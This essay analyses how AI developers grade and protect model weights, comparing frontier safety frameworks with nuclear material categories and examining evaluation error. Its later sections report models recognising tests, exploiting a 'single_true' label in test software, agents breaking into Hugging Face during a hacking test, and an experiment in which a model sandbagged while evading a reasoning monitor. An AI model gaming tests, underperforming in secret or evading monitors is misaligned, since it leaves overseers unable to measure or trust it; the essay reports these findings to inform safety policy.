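Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required a full assessment of a model if its effective compute, as judged by automated tests in risky fields, was at least four times that of the last model fully assessed. If raw compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold, and a fourfold rise takes about six months. The policy also required a full assessment after six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other techniques. Anthropic used a time limit for these improvements because it had no good way to measure their effect.

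Under the same policy, if a model required Anthropic's stricter security standard and the company hadn't yet met it, Anthropic would have to pause training on any new model whose effective compute reached that of the first. The company could track effective compute during training, so it could stop before it had a second set of weights that it couldn't protect.

The factor is hard to determine. Every Energy Department site uses the same fraction for plutonium oxide, but nobody has a fixed figure for algorithms. Heim and Koessler report that there is no agreement on which measure of performance to use or when in a model's development to take it. Loss is easy to measure and changes smoothly, but a regulator can learn little from it about real dangers. Tests of dangerous abilities are more relevant, but scores can jump suddenly, and a developer could deliberately train a model to do badly on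 them.

The factor also varies with model size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it estimates for 2017 to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes. The first was the move from the LSTM, an older design, to the transformer that language models now use, and the second was a better balance between the number of parameters and the amount of training data. If the total gain were 1,000-fold, these two changes would account for about 440-fold and everything else for little more than twofold.

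Both changes help large models more than small ones, so a factor measured at one scale can be badly wrong at another. Small developers may therefore gain much less than threefold a year, and for them a fixed cut-off would stay meaningful longer than the table above suggests.

Another method starts from test results. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale of ability and compares the results with training compute and release dates. It estimates that ability at a fixed level of compute rises by about 0.3 units a year, but the estimates range from 0.1 to 0.5.

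Anthropic's figures show how much guesswork can go into the factor. In October 2024 the company estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year since 2018. It multiplied 4.2 for raw compute by 2.8 for algorithms and 3 for improvements after pre-training, and called the last number an informal estimate. Without that number, the estimate would have been about twelvefold a year. To explain what it would mean for AI research to double its pace, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) uses a simpler example in which threefold growth in compute and a threefold gain in algorithms make ninefold progress. The policy bases its recommended protections on what models can do.

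Heim and Koessler advised regulators not to use effective compute yet, because checking it would require access to a company's secrets. They thought a standard basket of benchmarks might one day make it as useful as GDP per capita. But a developer would still have to test a model to find its effective compute, so regulators would lose much of raw compute's appeal, above all having a reliable number before training starts.

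## Capability thresholds as the categories

A capability threshold describes a dangerous ability directly, while training compute gives only a rough idea of what a model can do. An AI company specifies an ability that would make a model dangerous if stolen, such as guiding a science student through making a known biological weapon, and decides in advance how strongly to protect any model that has it. The ability corresponds to mass and enrichment in the nuclear table, and the security level to vaults and guards.

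The description comes from a threat model, which is an account of how someone could cause a particular disaster and what stops them now. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five conditions for tracking an ability. The ability must be measurable, and there must be a plausible way for it to lead to the harm. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it on the same scale or as cheaply with the tools of about 2021. Finally, it must be either immediate or impossible to repair.

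OpenAI tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. It keeps help with nuclear weapons on a separate list for further research, partly because it can't fully study it without access to classified information, and partly because a bomb-maker would still need fissile material. Guarding plutonium therefore makes a model's help with bomb design less dangerous.

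Some thresholds measure the difference a model makes. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with a novice who has every tool available in 2021. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes a similar comparison for new kinds of weapon, but its baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Fixing the year is important because if a company compared each model only with the previous one, a series of small improvements could add up to a very dangerous model without any of them crossing the threshold.

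Capability thresholds can also cover models that a compute cut-off misses. A small model distilled from a large one may take far fewer than 10^26 operations to train, but OpenAI's framework covers it if its abilities rise unexpectedly. However, a company can't test for an ability until the weights exist.

### Levels borrowed from biology laboratories

Anthropic introduced the best-known version of this idea, its AI Safety Levels (ASLs), in September 2023. It modelled them loosely on the American biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. A level 1 laboratory works with microbes that rarely make healthy people ill, and needs little more than a bench, a sink and basic precautions. Level 3 is for microbes that can cause serious disease when inhaled, such as the tuberculosis bacterium, so the laboratory has to draw air inwards. At level 4, for viruses such as Ebola, staff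 wear sealed suits with their own air supply or work through gloves in closed cabinets.

Biosafety levels aren't based on quantity, and in that respect they fit model weights better than nuclear categories do. Microbes multiply, so no amount of Ebola virus is safe to keep on an open bench. A thief can copy weights just as easily, so one stolen copy is as useful as fifty. A category table for models therefore doesn't need quantity cut-offs.

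Capability thresholds depend on the same kind of judgement as biosafety levels. Experts choose a biosafety level by considering how a microbe spreads, how ill it makes people, whether a treatment exists and what the laboratory plans to do with it.

The comparison with biosafety levels is least helpful on theft. Those levels exist mainly to protect staff and the public from accidents, and the United States has separate rules to keep dangerous microbes away from thieves. The nuclear table was designed to address theft. A company that bases its tiers on biosafety levels still has to decide which attackers each tier should stop.

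Anthropic first used the term ASL for both models and protections, then limited it to protections in October 2024. This is closer to laboratory practice, where biosafety levels describe laboratories and a separate scale of risk groups ranks microbes. A single scale suits models poorly, because a model can be expert at biology and mediocre at hacking, or the reverse. In 2025 Anthropic concluded that its capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", and it now lists them individually.

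### What Anthropic plans and what it recommends

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in effect since 8 July 2026, has four thresholds. For each one, Anthropic gives a plan that it expects to carry out whatever its competitors do, and a more ambitious recommendation for the whole industry. It says it can't commit to following the recommendations unilaterally.

**Known chemical and biological weapons.** A model crosses this threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it with potentially catastrophic results. Anthropic plans to keep protections at least as strong as its current ASL-3 set, which combines security controls with filters that block dangerous conversations. It recommends that the industry guard against opportunistic theft with measures such as central control of outside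 applications and software updates. RAND describes SL2 attackers as opportunistic, so the recommendation is probably close to SL2, though Anthropic doesn't name a level.

**Novel chemical and biological weapons.** At this threshold, the model can substitute for one of the world's few hundred leading specialists. With its help, a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs could develop and use a new weapon with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. Anthropic recommends security roughly in line with SL4. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats early.

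The plan falls well short of the recommendation, which would cover routine operations by state agencies. The ASL-3 security standard of May 2025 did not cover sophisticated insiders, state-recruited insiders, or state programmes that specifically target Anthropic.

Anthropic gave reasons for leaving out these insiders. The biological danger it was concerned about required many people to have access to a model without safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats a model's safeguards on almost any request, was more likely than theft to give them that access. It also said few employees would be able to steal the weights.

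The comparison with jailbreaks gets weaker as jailbreaks become harder. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for an earlier model. Theft is less likely when few employees are capable of it, but a single employee who published the weights could give everyone a model without safeguards, which is the outcome Anthropic feared.

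**Misaligned models in high-stakes settings.** This threshold covers models that people rely on heavily and that could sabotage their work, for instance by interfering with how a company trains the next model. Anthropic recommends monitoring, code review and limits on what the model can access. It sets no level of protection against theft for this threshold, because the danger comes from what the model does inside the organisation that uses it.

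A model reaches the last threshold, **automated research**, when it can do, or dramatically speed up, the work of large teams of leading researchers in fields such as weapons development or AI. For now, Anthropic tests for this only in AI research. It recommends roughly SL4, along with controls that would stop even the chief executive from misusing the model. Its own plan doesn't set a security level, but includes ambitious research into security against the world's best-resourced attackers and complete records of its AI development, which AI would search for signs of trouble.

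Even the recommendation seems too low for its purpose. Anthropic wants companies to make a strong argument that stealing the weights won't help anyone cause a catastrophe, including groups backed by the most powerful states. But a model that could replace an AI company's research staff would be an obvious target for a state's top-priority operations, and SL5 is the RAND level meant to stop those.

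Anthropic also says that protection should match the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime, so members of the regime wouldn't have to treat one another as threats. If a powerful country joined, the recommended protection for the same weights could therefore fall. Nuclear categories don't change in this way, and two kilograms of plutonium is Category I regardless of which treaties neighbouring countries have signed. Lowering the protection for weights has some logic, since a country that accepts strict rules is less likely to misuse a stolen model, but that country could still lose its copy to someone else.

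Anthropic makes firmer promises in two situations, both involving models that cross the automated-research threshold. If it is clearly ahead of its competitors, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs. Neither promise applies in a close race with a careless competitor, when the temptation to continue with weak security would be greatest.

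### Google DeepMind's recommended levels

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, recommends a RAND level for each kind of misuse, which makes it the framework most like the nuclear table.

The framework recommends SL2 for a model that gives people with low to medium resources enough help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to cause severe additional harm. The same level applies to models that give comparable help with high-impact cyberattacks, or that can manipulate people's beliefs and behaviour on a harmful scale. The framework recommends SL3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress, and SL4 for one that can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost. It also has exploratory thresholds for models that might escape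 human control, where the main response is to monitor the model.

The higher levels for AI research make sense, because states and rival companies would want a model that can do it, and whoever stole the model could use it to develop other dangerous abilities. SL2 is harder to justify for weapons of mass destruction. A terrorist group, or a criminal gang that wanted to sell it the weights, could easily spend more than the $10,000 that RAND assumes for an SL2 attacker.

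Google DeepMind presents these levels as recommendations for the whole field. It argues that one company's security does society little good if other developers leave equally capable models exposed. This supports a common standard, but one company's good security still leaves thieves one fewer place to steal such a model.

### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI has two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of its three areas. A High capability significantly increases an existing danger, and a Critical one creates a new kind of danger.

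In biology and chemistry, a High model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. A Critical model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole process of making a biological threat by itself when connected to laboratory equipment.

In cybersecurity, a High model removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

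For AI research, a High model is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. A Critical model can fully automate the research. OpenAI would recognise this either from an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists, or from progress at five times the 2024 pace, sustained for several months.

Every High capability requires the same security controls. OpenAI lists six groups of them: threat modelling, layered defences, access, software development and suppliers, daily operations, and audits. For example, staff must log in with multi-factor authentication, and outside auditors must check the controls regularly. OpenAI relies on security standards that many industries use and doesn't give a RAND security level.

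*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on an internet forum, argues that nobody can use principles like these to judge how secure a company is. Two companies could both require strong logins and regular audits, yet only one might stop a criminal gang. The critique also asks OpenAI to say which attackers it expects to withstand and which it doesn't, as Anthropic had done.

OpenAI's framework requires it to halt further development for Critical abilities until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, but the framework does not contain that standard. The framework dates from April 2025, and OpenAI was still applying its thresholds in September 2026, when it designated Astra as its first Critical model, for cybersecurity. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026)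 that it would revise the framework. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, describes work on another framework that would require structured evidence of safety before large training runs.

OpenAI did strengthen security for Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it promised better protection and encryption of the weights, isolated test environments and tighter limits on network access. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also lists encryption of checkpoints, the copies of the weights saved during training. These measures would make theft harder, but they aren't a standard that an outsider could use to check Astra or the next Critical model. OpenAI said Astra's safeguards had to cover severe harm from misuse by malicious people and from unauthorised actions by the model. It didn't treat theft of the weights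 as a separate route to harm, although refusals and monitoring on OpenAI's own machines can't stop someone who has a copy.

OpenAI published a second set of categories in May 2026, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet Californian and European rules. The framework has three tiers of ability for cyberattacks, for weapons and for loss of control. When announcing it, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. The new framework's security section lists measures for protecting unreleased weights, including encryption and approval by several people, but doesn't vary them by tier as nuclear rules vary protection by category of material.

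### How the three compare

The table matches each ability to the nearest threshold in each framework, since no two companies define them identically.

| Ability | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps novices make known chemical or biological weapons | Plans at least ASL-3, recommends precautions against opportunistic theft | SL2 | High controls |
| Helps experts develop novel ones | Plans at least ASL-3, recommends roughly SL4 | SL2, with no separate threshold | Halt until a Critical standard exists |
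| Automates cyberattacks on reasonably well-defended targets | No threshold | SL2 | High controls |
| Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems | No threshold | SL2, with no separate threshold | Halt until a Critical standard exists |
| Greatly speeds up AI research | Same as full automation, once the pace of progress doubles | SL3 | High controls, or Critical at five times the 2024 pace |
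| Fully automates AI research | Plans research into stronger security, recommends roughly SL4 | SL4 | Halt until a Critical standard exists |
| Attackers left out | Under ASL-3, states that target the company, sophisticated insiders and insiders recruited by a state | At SL2, insiders, organised criminals and states; at SL3, states; at SL4, states' top-priority operations | Not stated |

The companies' policies differ most on hacking. A model with Astra's abilities is in OpenAI's top category, needs only SL2 under Google DeepMind's framework, and crosses no specific threshold in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic can still discuss cyberattacks in its regular risk reports, but that doesn't automatically trigger a security level. Nuclear material, by contrast, keeps its category when it moves from one company to another. Because protection for AI models varies by company, a thief who can choose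 between equally capable models will target the company that protects its model least.

Anthropic and OpenAI also set different thresholds for the pace of AI research. Suppose AI progress tripled in speed and the trend pointed to further acceleration. That could put a model over Anthropic's threshold, which requires only a doubling, and call for roughly SL4. OpenAI's Critical definition requires a fivefold speed-up, so OpenAI would require only its High controls unless the model also outperformed human research scientists.

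OpenAI allows itself to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It would first have to confirm that this had happened and conclude that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. For the risk of theft, this is reasonable if the other developer has published its weights, which is also when the Diffusion Rule would have relaxed protection. If the other developer has only secured its weights poorly and nobody has stolen them yet, relaxing security would give thieves a second easy target.

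### Words in place of kilograms

An AI company has to interpret words such as "meaningful" and "significantly" to apply its thresholds, whereas a nuclear site can weigh its plutonium. According to the critique of OpenAI's framework, it is unclear whether a model reaches the High threshold for biology if it enables 0.01% of novices to create a weapon, or only if it enables all of them. Among a million people with the relevant background, 0.01% is 100 people. Another concern in the critique is that a model could make human hackers far more productive before it automated anything, and so do great damage while remaining below the High threshold for cybersecurity.

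The two OpenAI documents show that a threshold may correspond only loosely to an amount of harm. The Preparedness Framework is concerned with thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while the governance framework covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Yet the governance framework's second and third tiers for biological and chemical weapons use almost the same words as the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical thresholds. If OpenAI had derived the thresholds from the amount of harm, those in the governance framework should have been lower.

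Anthropic has tried to put numbers on automated research. One test is whether its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Another is whether the pace of AI progress has doubled, plausibly because of automation. If normal progress is ninefold a year, doubling the pace means 81-fold a year, because the company makes two years of progress in one.

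Even with numbers, the doubling test is an awkward way to grade weights. Under the July revision, a model wouldn't meet it if AI tools made research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but overall progress held steady or slowed, perhaps because other sources of progress were shrinking. Anthropic chose this test because it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and it admits that the threshold has been hard to define. But stolen weights would be just as useful to a thief whether or not progress had slowed at the company they came from. A security category should depend on the weights, as attractiveness depends on the nuclear material and not on the building around it.

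Anthropic's view is that no one can yet specify the right tests and protections far in advance. It found fixed lists of controls for future models too rigid, and now prefers to describe the argument a developer should be able to make and the attackers that argument should cover. This leaves room for better defences and for discovering that an old one no longer works. It also makes the category harder to apply consistently because, as Anthropic accepts, developers may have very different ideas of a good argument. Anthropic would like outside bodies to judge these arguments.

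### One file with many abilities

A nuclear site can protect plutonium in one vault differently from low-enriched uranium in another, but an AI company can't protect a model's knowledge of viruses separately from its skill at writing advertisements, because both are spread through the same weights. All the weights therefore need the strictest grade of protection that any of the model's capabilities requires.

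This means one dangerous ability in a general-purpose model can require expensive security for thousands of harmless uses. The categories also become less useful if a company's best models all cross the same high threshold. They still separate those models from older and smaller ones, but they no longer show which of the best models needs the most protection.

Taking the strictest grade also ignores combinations of capabilities. A model might fall just short of the thresholds for both hacking and biology, yet help someone break into a laboratory's computers and then use what they found. The Energy Department can add plutonium metal and oxide because it has a conversion factor, but nobody has one for hacking and biology. OpenAI does warn that one combination, strong hacking skills and the ability to work for long periods without human direction, might let a model escape the company's controls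 and undermine its ability to manage every other risk.

A company could sometimes lower the grade by changing the model. OpenAI's list of possible safeguards includes filtering dangerous material out of the training data and removing specific knowledge after training. These changes remain in the weights if someone steals them, unlike a filter on customers' requests. They are the nearest equivalent to diluting plutonium, but they justify a lower category only if a thief can't easily put the knowledge back.

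### When the required protection doesn't exist

A nuclear site that can't meet Category I requirements shouldn't receive Category I material. An AI developer creates its own dangerous models, so the equivalent rule is to stop training before it produces a model the developer can't secure to the required level. OpenAI's halt for Critical models comes closest to that rule. But by its wording, the halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard, which it can write after seeing what the model can do.

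Anthropic and Google DeepMind name a security level for their highest thresholds, but SL4 is about one step above the leading companies' estimated security. Anthropic refuses to promise SL4 unilaterally because it sees a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research on the most advanced models.

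The argument is stronger for deciding whether to build a model than how to guard it. A company that falls behind may lose influence over how others use AI. But if it builds the model without adequate security, a thief can steal the model and give it to the developers or governments the company was trying to stay ahead of.

The problem is worse because capabilities can advance faster than companies can build protection. OpenAI deployed its first model with High cyber abilities in February 2026 and designated Astra as Critical on 1 September, less than seven months later, while secure buildings and specialised chips take years. A company that starts on them only when a model crosses the threshold will be too late, so the threshold for starting the work has to be much lower than the one that requires the finished protection. Anthropic has suggested something similar for automated research, with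 earlier or more easily measured thresholds that would trigger less demanding precautions, but version 3.4 doesn't include any.

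## Evaluation results as the measurement

A company has to test its model to apply a capability threshold, so test scores have to serve as the measurement for model weights, as mass does for plutonium.

Staff at a nuclear site can work out how wrong their scale might be by weighing reference pieces of known mass, and they state that error with later measurements. Suppose the error is 5 grams. A piece of plutonium measured at 1,950 grams is then safely below the two-kilogram cut-off for Category I. The category is in doubt only if a reading falls within 5 grams of the cut-off, and a more accurate scale can resolve that doubt.

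Testers can calculate part of a model's error in a similar way. If a model gets a share p of n questions right, the margin of error from the choice of questions is roughly:

margin ≈ 2 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

A score of 80% on 60 questions has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, and using four times as many questions would halve it. But the formula leaves out two uncertainties that may be much larger. The testers may have failed to get the model's best performance, and the questions may be a poor guide to whether anyone could cause a disaster with the model. OpenAI acknowledged in September 2026 that it is hard to make safety arguments for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of ability.

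### What each kind of evidence can show

Automated tests are the easiest evidence to gather, because a computer can run and mark them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, covers four tests of the laboratory knowledge that a novice would need to make a known biological weapon. The cut-offs are based on how human experts performed.

| Subject of the test | Questions | Cut-off | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
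|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in virology experiments | 322 | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 108 | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Know-how that specialists rarely write down | 60 | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 156 | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

Astra passed three of the four cut-offs when refusals were counted as correct, and OpenAI treated it as High in biology as a precaution. The results are somewhat inconsistent, since Astra passed the test on unpublished procedures but failed the one on published procedures.

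The cut-offs also don't measure danger. On the virology test, 36 virologists averaged 22.1%, and OpenAI set the cut-off near the score that the top fifth reached. A model that passes is better than most specialists at working out on paper why an experiment failed. A beginner using the model might still be unable to carry out the experiment, either because they don't know what to ask or because they lack the manual skill to follow its advice.

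In expert red-teaming, specialists use the model themselves or set it a realistic task to see how much harm it could do. OpenAI's security experts asked Astra to break into a widely used browser and an operating system, both hardened against attack. They could supervise for safety but couldn't suggest ideas. Astra found previously unknown flaws in the browser and had a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then realised that their copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra broke through the operating system's defences within 12 hours.

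A success like this proves that the model has the ability, but a failure proves much less, because another tester might have got more out of the model. Irregular, an outside security company, gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's experts had given Astra web access, its highest effort setting and up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular worked without access to the public internet. If OpenAI had relied on Irregular's results alone, it might have given Astra a lower grade.

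The biology thresholds describe how much a model helps, and trials that compare people with and without the model come closest to measuring this. Researchers randomly divide beginners into two groups, give one group the model and the other only ordinary sources, and count how many in each complete a set of laboratory tasks. The tasks have to be harmless substitutes for the dangerous ones.

These trials are slow and often inconclusive. Anthropic (2026) supported an extensive trial in a working laboratory and found the results ambiguous, especially because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. OpenAI says laboratory trials might eventually change its view that Astra belongs in the High grade.

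Even a large trial can be inconclusive. Suppose 3 of 100 people succeed without the model and 6 of 100 succeed with it. The success rate has doubled, but the margin of error on the 3-point difference is about 6 points, so the result is compatible with both no benefit and a roughly fourfold gain. Halving the margin would take four times as many people, all of whom would need laboratory space and supervision.

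### Why a score is a lower bound

Elicitation means drawing out a model's best performance. OpenAI describes its test results as a lower bound on what Astra can do, because better prompts, further training, longer runs or different tools might reveal more.

Repeated attempts alone can greatly increase how many tasks a model solves. Irregular found that Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts on average across ten long hacking scenarios, but solved nine of the ten at least once. A thief with a copy of the weights can try as often as the available chips allow, and no one can cut off access.

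Refusals can hide even more. Astra's 63.33% on the 60-question test in the table is 38 correct answers, and it refused or avoided another 16 questions. Answering 10 of those correctly would have brought it to the 80% cut-off. Someone who stole the weights could train the refusals away, so the score without refusals is the relevant one for security. OpenAI tested for Critical biological ability with a "helpful-only" version of Astra, which doesn't have the usual training to refuse.

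Testers can also miss simple ways to get better results from a model. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year of testing and admitted that some tests had omitted basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing before answering or keeping the best of several attempts. It thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated the model's capabilities. It also went from three months to six between rounds of testing so that staff wouldn't have to rush. The longer interval should improve the measurements, but models have more time to improve between them.

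A grade for model weights has to allow for what people might later learn to do with them, because elicitation techniques that researchers invent after a theft also work on the stolen copy. The developer can retest its own copy and strengthen its protection, but the thief already has the file. A stolen quantity of plutonium, by contrast, does not grow after the theft.

Suppose a company sets a cut-off of 50% on a test of some dangerous ability. (This example is also invented.) Its model scores 42%, with an error of 5 points. That puts the model at 47% at most, below the cut-off. But the company thinks better elicitation could add up to 10 points, so the highest plausible score is:

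42 + 5 + 10 = 57%

The company therefore can't rule out the higher grade. With the same error and possible gain, it could do so only for a model that scored below 35%. If it assigns the higher grade whenever it is unsure, its real cut-off is 35%, whatever figure is in its policy. The possible gain of 10 points is a guess based on how much earlier techniques helped, and a company that wanted to avoid expensive security could guess lower.

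### Safety buffers

A company can allow for these errors by setting its alarm threshold well below the dangerous level. The nuclear table has a similar buffer, since Category I starts at 2 kilograms of plutonium and a significant quantity is 8 kilograms. That gap is easy to interpret because kilograms can be added together.

Anthropic tried to define a buffer in effective compute. Its first policy, from September 2023, mentioned a sixfold scaling buffer. The idea was that a test should give a warning while models were still about six times short of the effective compute at which they would become dangerous. If effective compute grew fifteenfold a year, as in the earlier example, a sixfold buffer would last about eight months:

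ln 6 ÷ ln 15 ≈ 0.66 years

Anthropic reported in its October 2024 review that it hadn't designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer. Its methods didn't let it predict a buffer with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions.

To set the buffer, a company has to know which score corresponds to danger and how quickly scores rise with compute. Suppose a model scores 30% and danger begins at 60%. If each doubling of compute adds 10 points, sixfold growth in compute (about 2.6 doublings) brings the model to 56%, and the buffer is large enough. At 15 points per doubling, the model reaches 69% and the buffer is too small. The company has to estimate that rate from a few earlier models and hope that the next one doesn't improve suddenly.

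Anthropic considered the risk minimal as long as ability improved fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might need numerical predictions in future. With a buffer stated in test points, the company would not need to predict scaling, but it would still have to decide which score is dangerous.

### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic had to grade a model without clear evidence of which protections it required. Anthropic had kept its previous leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, under its ordinary ASL-2 standard because it judged the model to be far enough below the threshold for help with known weapons. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet had improved somewhat on proxy tasks for biological weapons work, so Anthropic decided to apply stronger protections to its next leading model even if it hadn't yet established that the model required them.

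Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives two reasons for activating the protections early: the company wanted to be able to use them before it had to, and it expected to need time to refine them.

Claude Opus 4 then did clearly better than its predecessor. It was stronger on tasks about acquiring a virus, more worrying in sessions with expert red-teamers, and better at using tools. Some outside testers said it was qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. Anthropic concluded that it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, though none of these results showed that it had. Anthropic also noted that models take longer to assess as they get closer to a threshold.

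Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. The new protections for the weights included limits on outgoing data, control over the software on staff computers, and a requirement for two people to authorise sensitive actions. Anthropic also determined that Opus 4 didn't need the stricter ASL-4 standard. Claude Sonnet 4, also new, improved less and didn't approach the ASL-3 threshold.

The higher grade also covered fewer attackers than it would have a few weeks earlier. Until 14 May, the only insiders Anthropic had explicitly excluded from the ASL-3 security standard were highly sophisticated ones working for a state.

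Anthropic said it might return Opus 4 to ASL-2 if further tests showed that ASL-2 was enough. By February 2026, it was describing a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, which meant it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results weren't strong evidence that the risk was high.

The decision to apply ASL-3 still looks right, because nobody can recover stolen weights and Anthropic found the cost reasonable. Treating a model whose capabilities are uncertain as dangerous is much harder when the next level of protection doesn't exist.

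### Astra

OpenAI's doubts in August 2026 concerned Critical, its highest grade. OpenAI requires safeguards for a Critical model during development as well as before release, so a doubtful result at this level can interrupt research.

The doubt arose after a security breach in July, when OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra wasn't involved. OpenAI immediately stopped running its leading models on research computers for work that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case which work could resume.

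On 6 August, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, and it announced this the next day. It tightened protection of the weights and paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet its stricter security requirements. It had also told the US government that it planned to delay the release, according to a White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

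On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, and many Astra projects were waiting to move to more secure systems. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety concerns.

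The doubtful test result and the Hugging Face break-in probably both contributed to that pause. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards weren't a direct reaction to the break-in specifically, but it later wrote that it had paused the training after the break-in to make its training systems more secure.

The large training run restarted on 28 August under new safety and security requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI decided that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. It released the model two days later, 27 days after announcing its doubts, and restricted the most advanced hacking abilities to approved users.

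OpenAI could reach a firm conclusion partly because hacking is easier to test than biology. Its experts could give Astra real software in an isolated laboratory and see whether it broke in, which is very close to what the threshold describes. Nobody can safely or legally test a biological threshold by having volunteers make a weapon, so Anthropic had to rely on substitutes. The same policy of grading upward may therefore lead to a short precaution for hacking and an indefinite one for biology.

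Astra's weights existed before the evaluation results that raised its grade, so a thief who took an early copy in July would have faced weaker protection. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes safeguards that begin during research, when models should run in isolated environments. A provisional grade based on training compute could similarly protect weights from theft before evaluation results are available.

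### Tests that stop working

A test becomes saturated when models score so highly that it can no longer distinguish between them. OpenAI retired two hacking tests for the High threshold because they were saturated, and is considering retiring two of the four biology tests in the table. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, even at the lowest effort setting OpenAI tried. A saturated test can still show that a model is above an old cut-off, but it can't show by how much, or whether the model has reached the next one.

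Contamination can make a score too high, because a model may have seen the answers, or facts that lead to them, during training. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different flaw in the same program and attacked through that. OpenAI built a replacement from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found two previously unknown flaws.

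The test itself may be faulty. OpenAI had been using a biology test in which the model had to find which of five designed proteins would bind to a target. Exactly one always did, but the model wasn't supposed to know that there was only one. Some versions of the model in training worked this out from a label in the test software containing "single_true". The clue mattered because picking one of the five at random would be right 20% of the time, and the cut-off was only 30%. Astra scored 0%, and OpenAI retired the test.

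Models increasingly recognise that they are being tested. Apollo Research, an outside group that studies deception by AI models, found signs of this in 50.6% of Astra's written reasoning at maximum effort. At the next setting down, the figure was 41.1% for Astra and 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rate of bad behaviour in the tests wasn't substantial evidence about how it would behave elsewhere, partly because Apollo had only three days for testing.

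Apollo tested Astra's conduct, and a model that behaves well because it is being watched doesn't necessarily hide its abilities. Recognising a test matters for grading weights if the model then performs badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

OpenAI told Astra to underperform on 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate errors. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra underperforming in secret.

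These experiments make a low score harder to trust, though they aren't evidence that Astra underperforms without instructions. In the earlier example with a 50% cut-off, a drop of 16 points would turn a true score of 58% into 42%, and the company would see nothing wrong. Training a copy of the model on similar tasks should make it harder for the model to score below its ability. It would also give a better idea of what a thief could get from the weights, because a thief could do the same.

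### Whether grading upward leaves distinct grades

If companies grade upward whenever they are unsure, every leading model could end up in the top grade.

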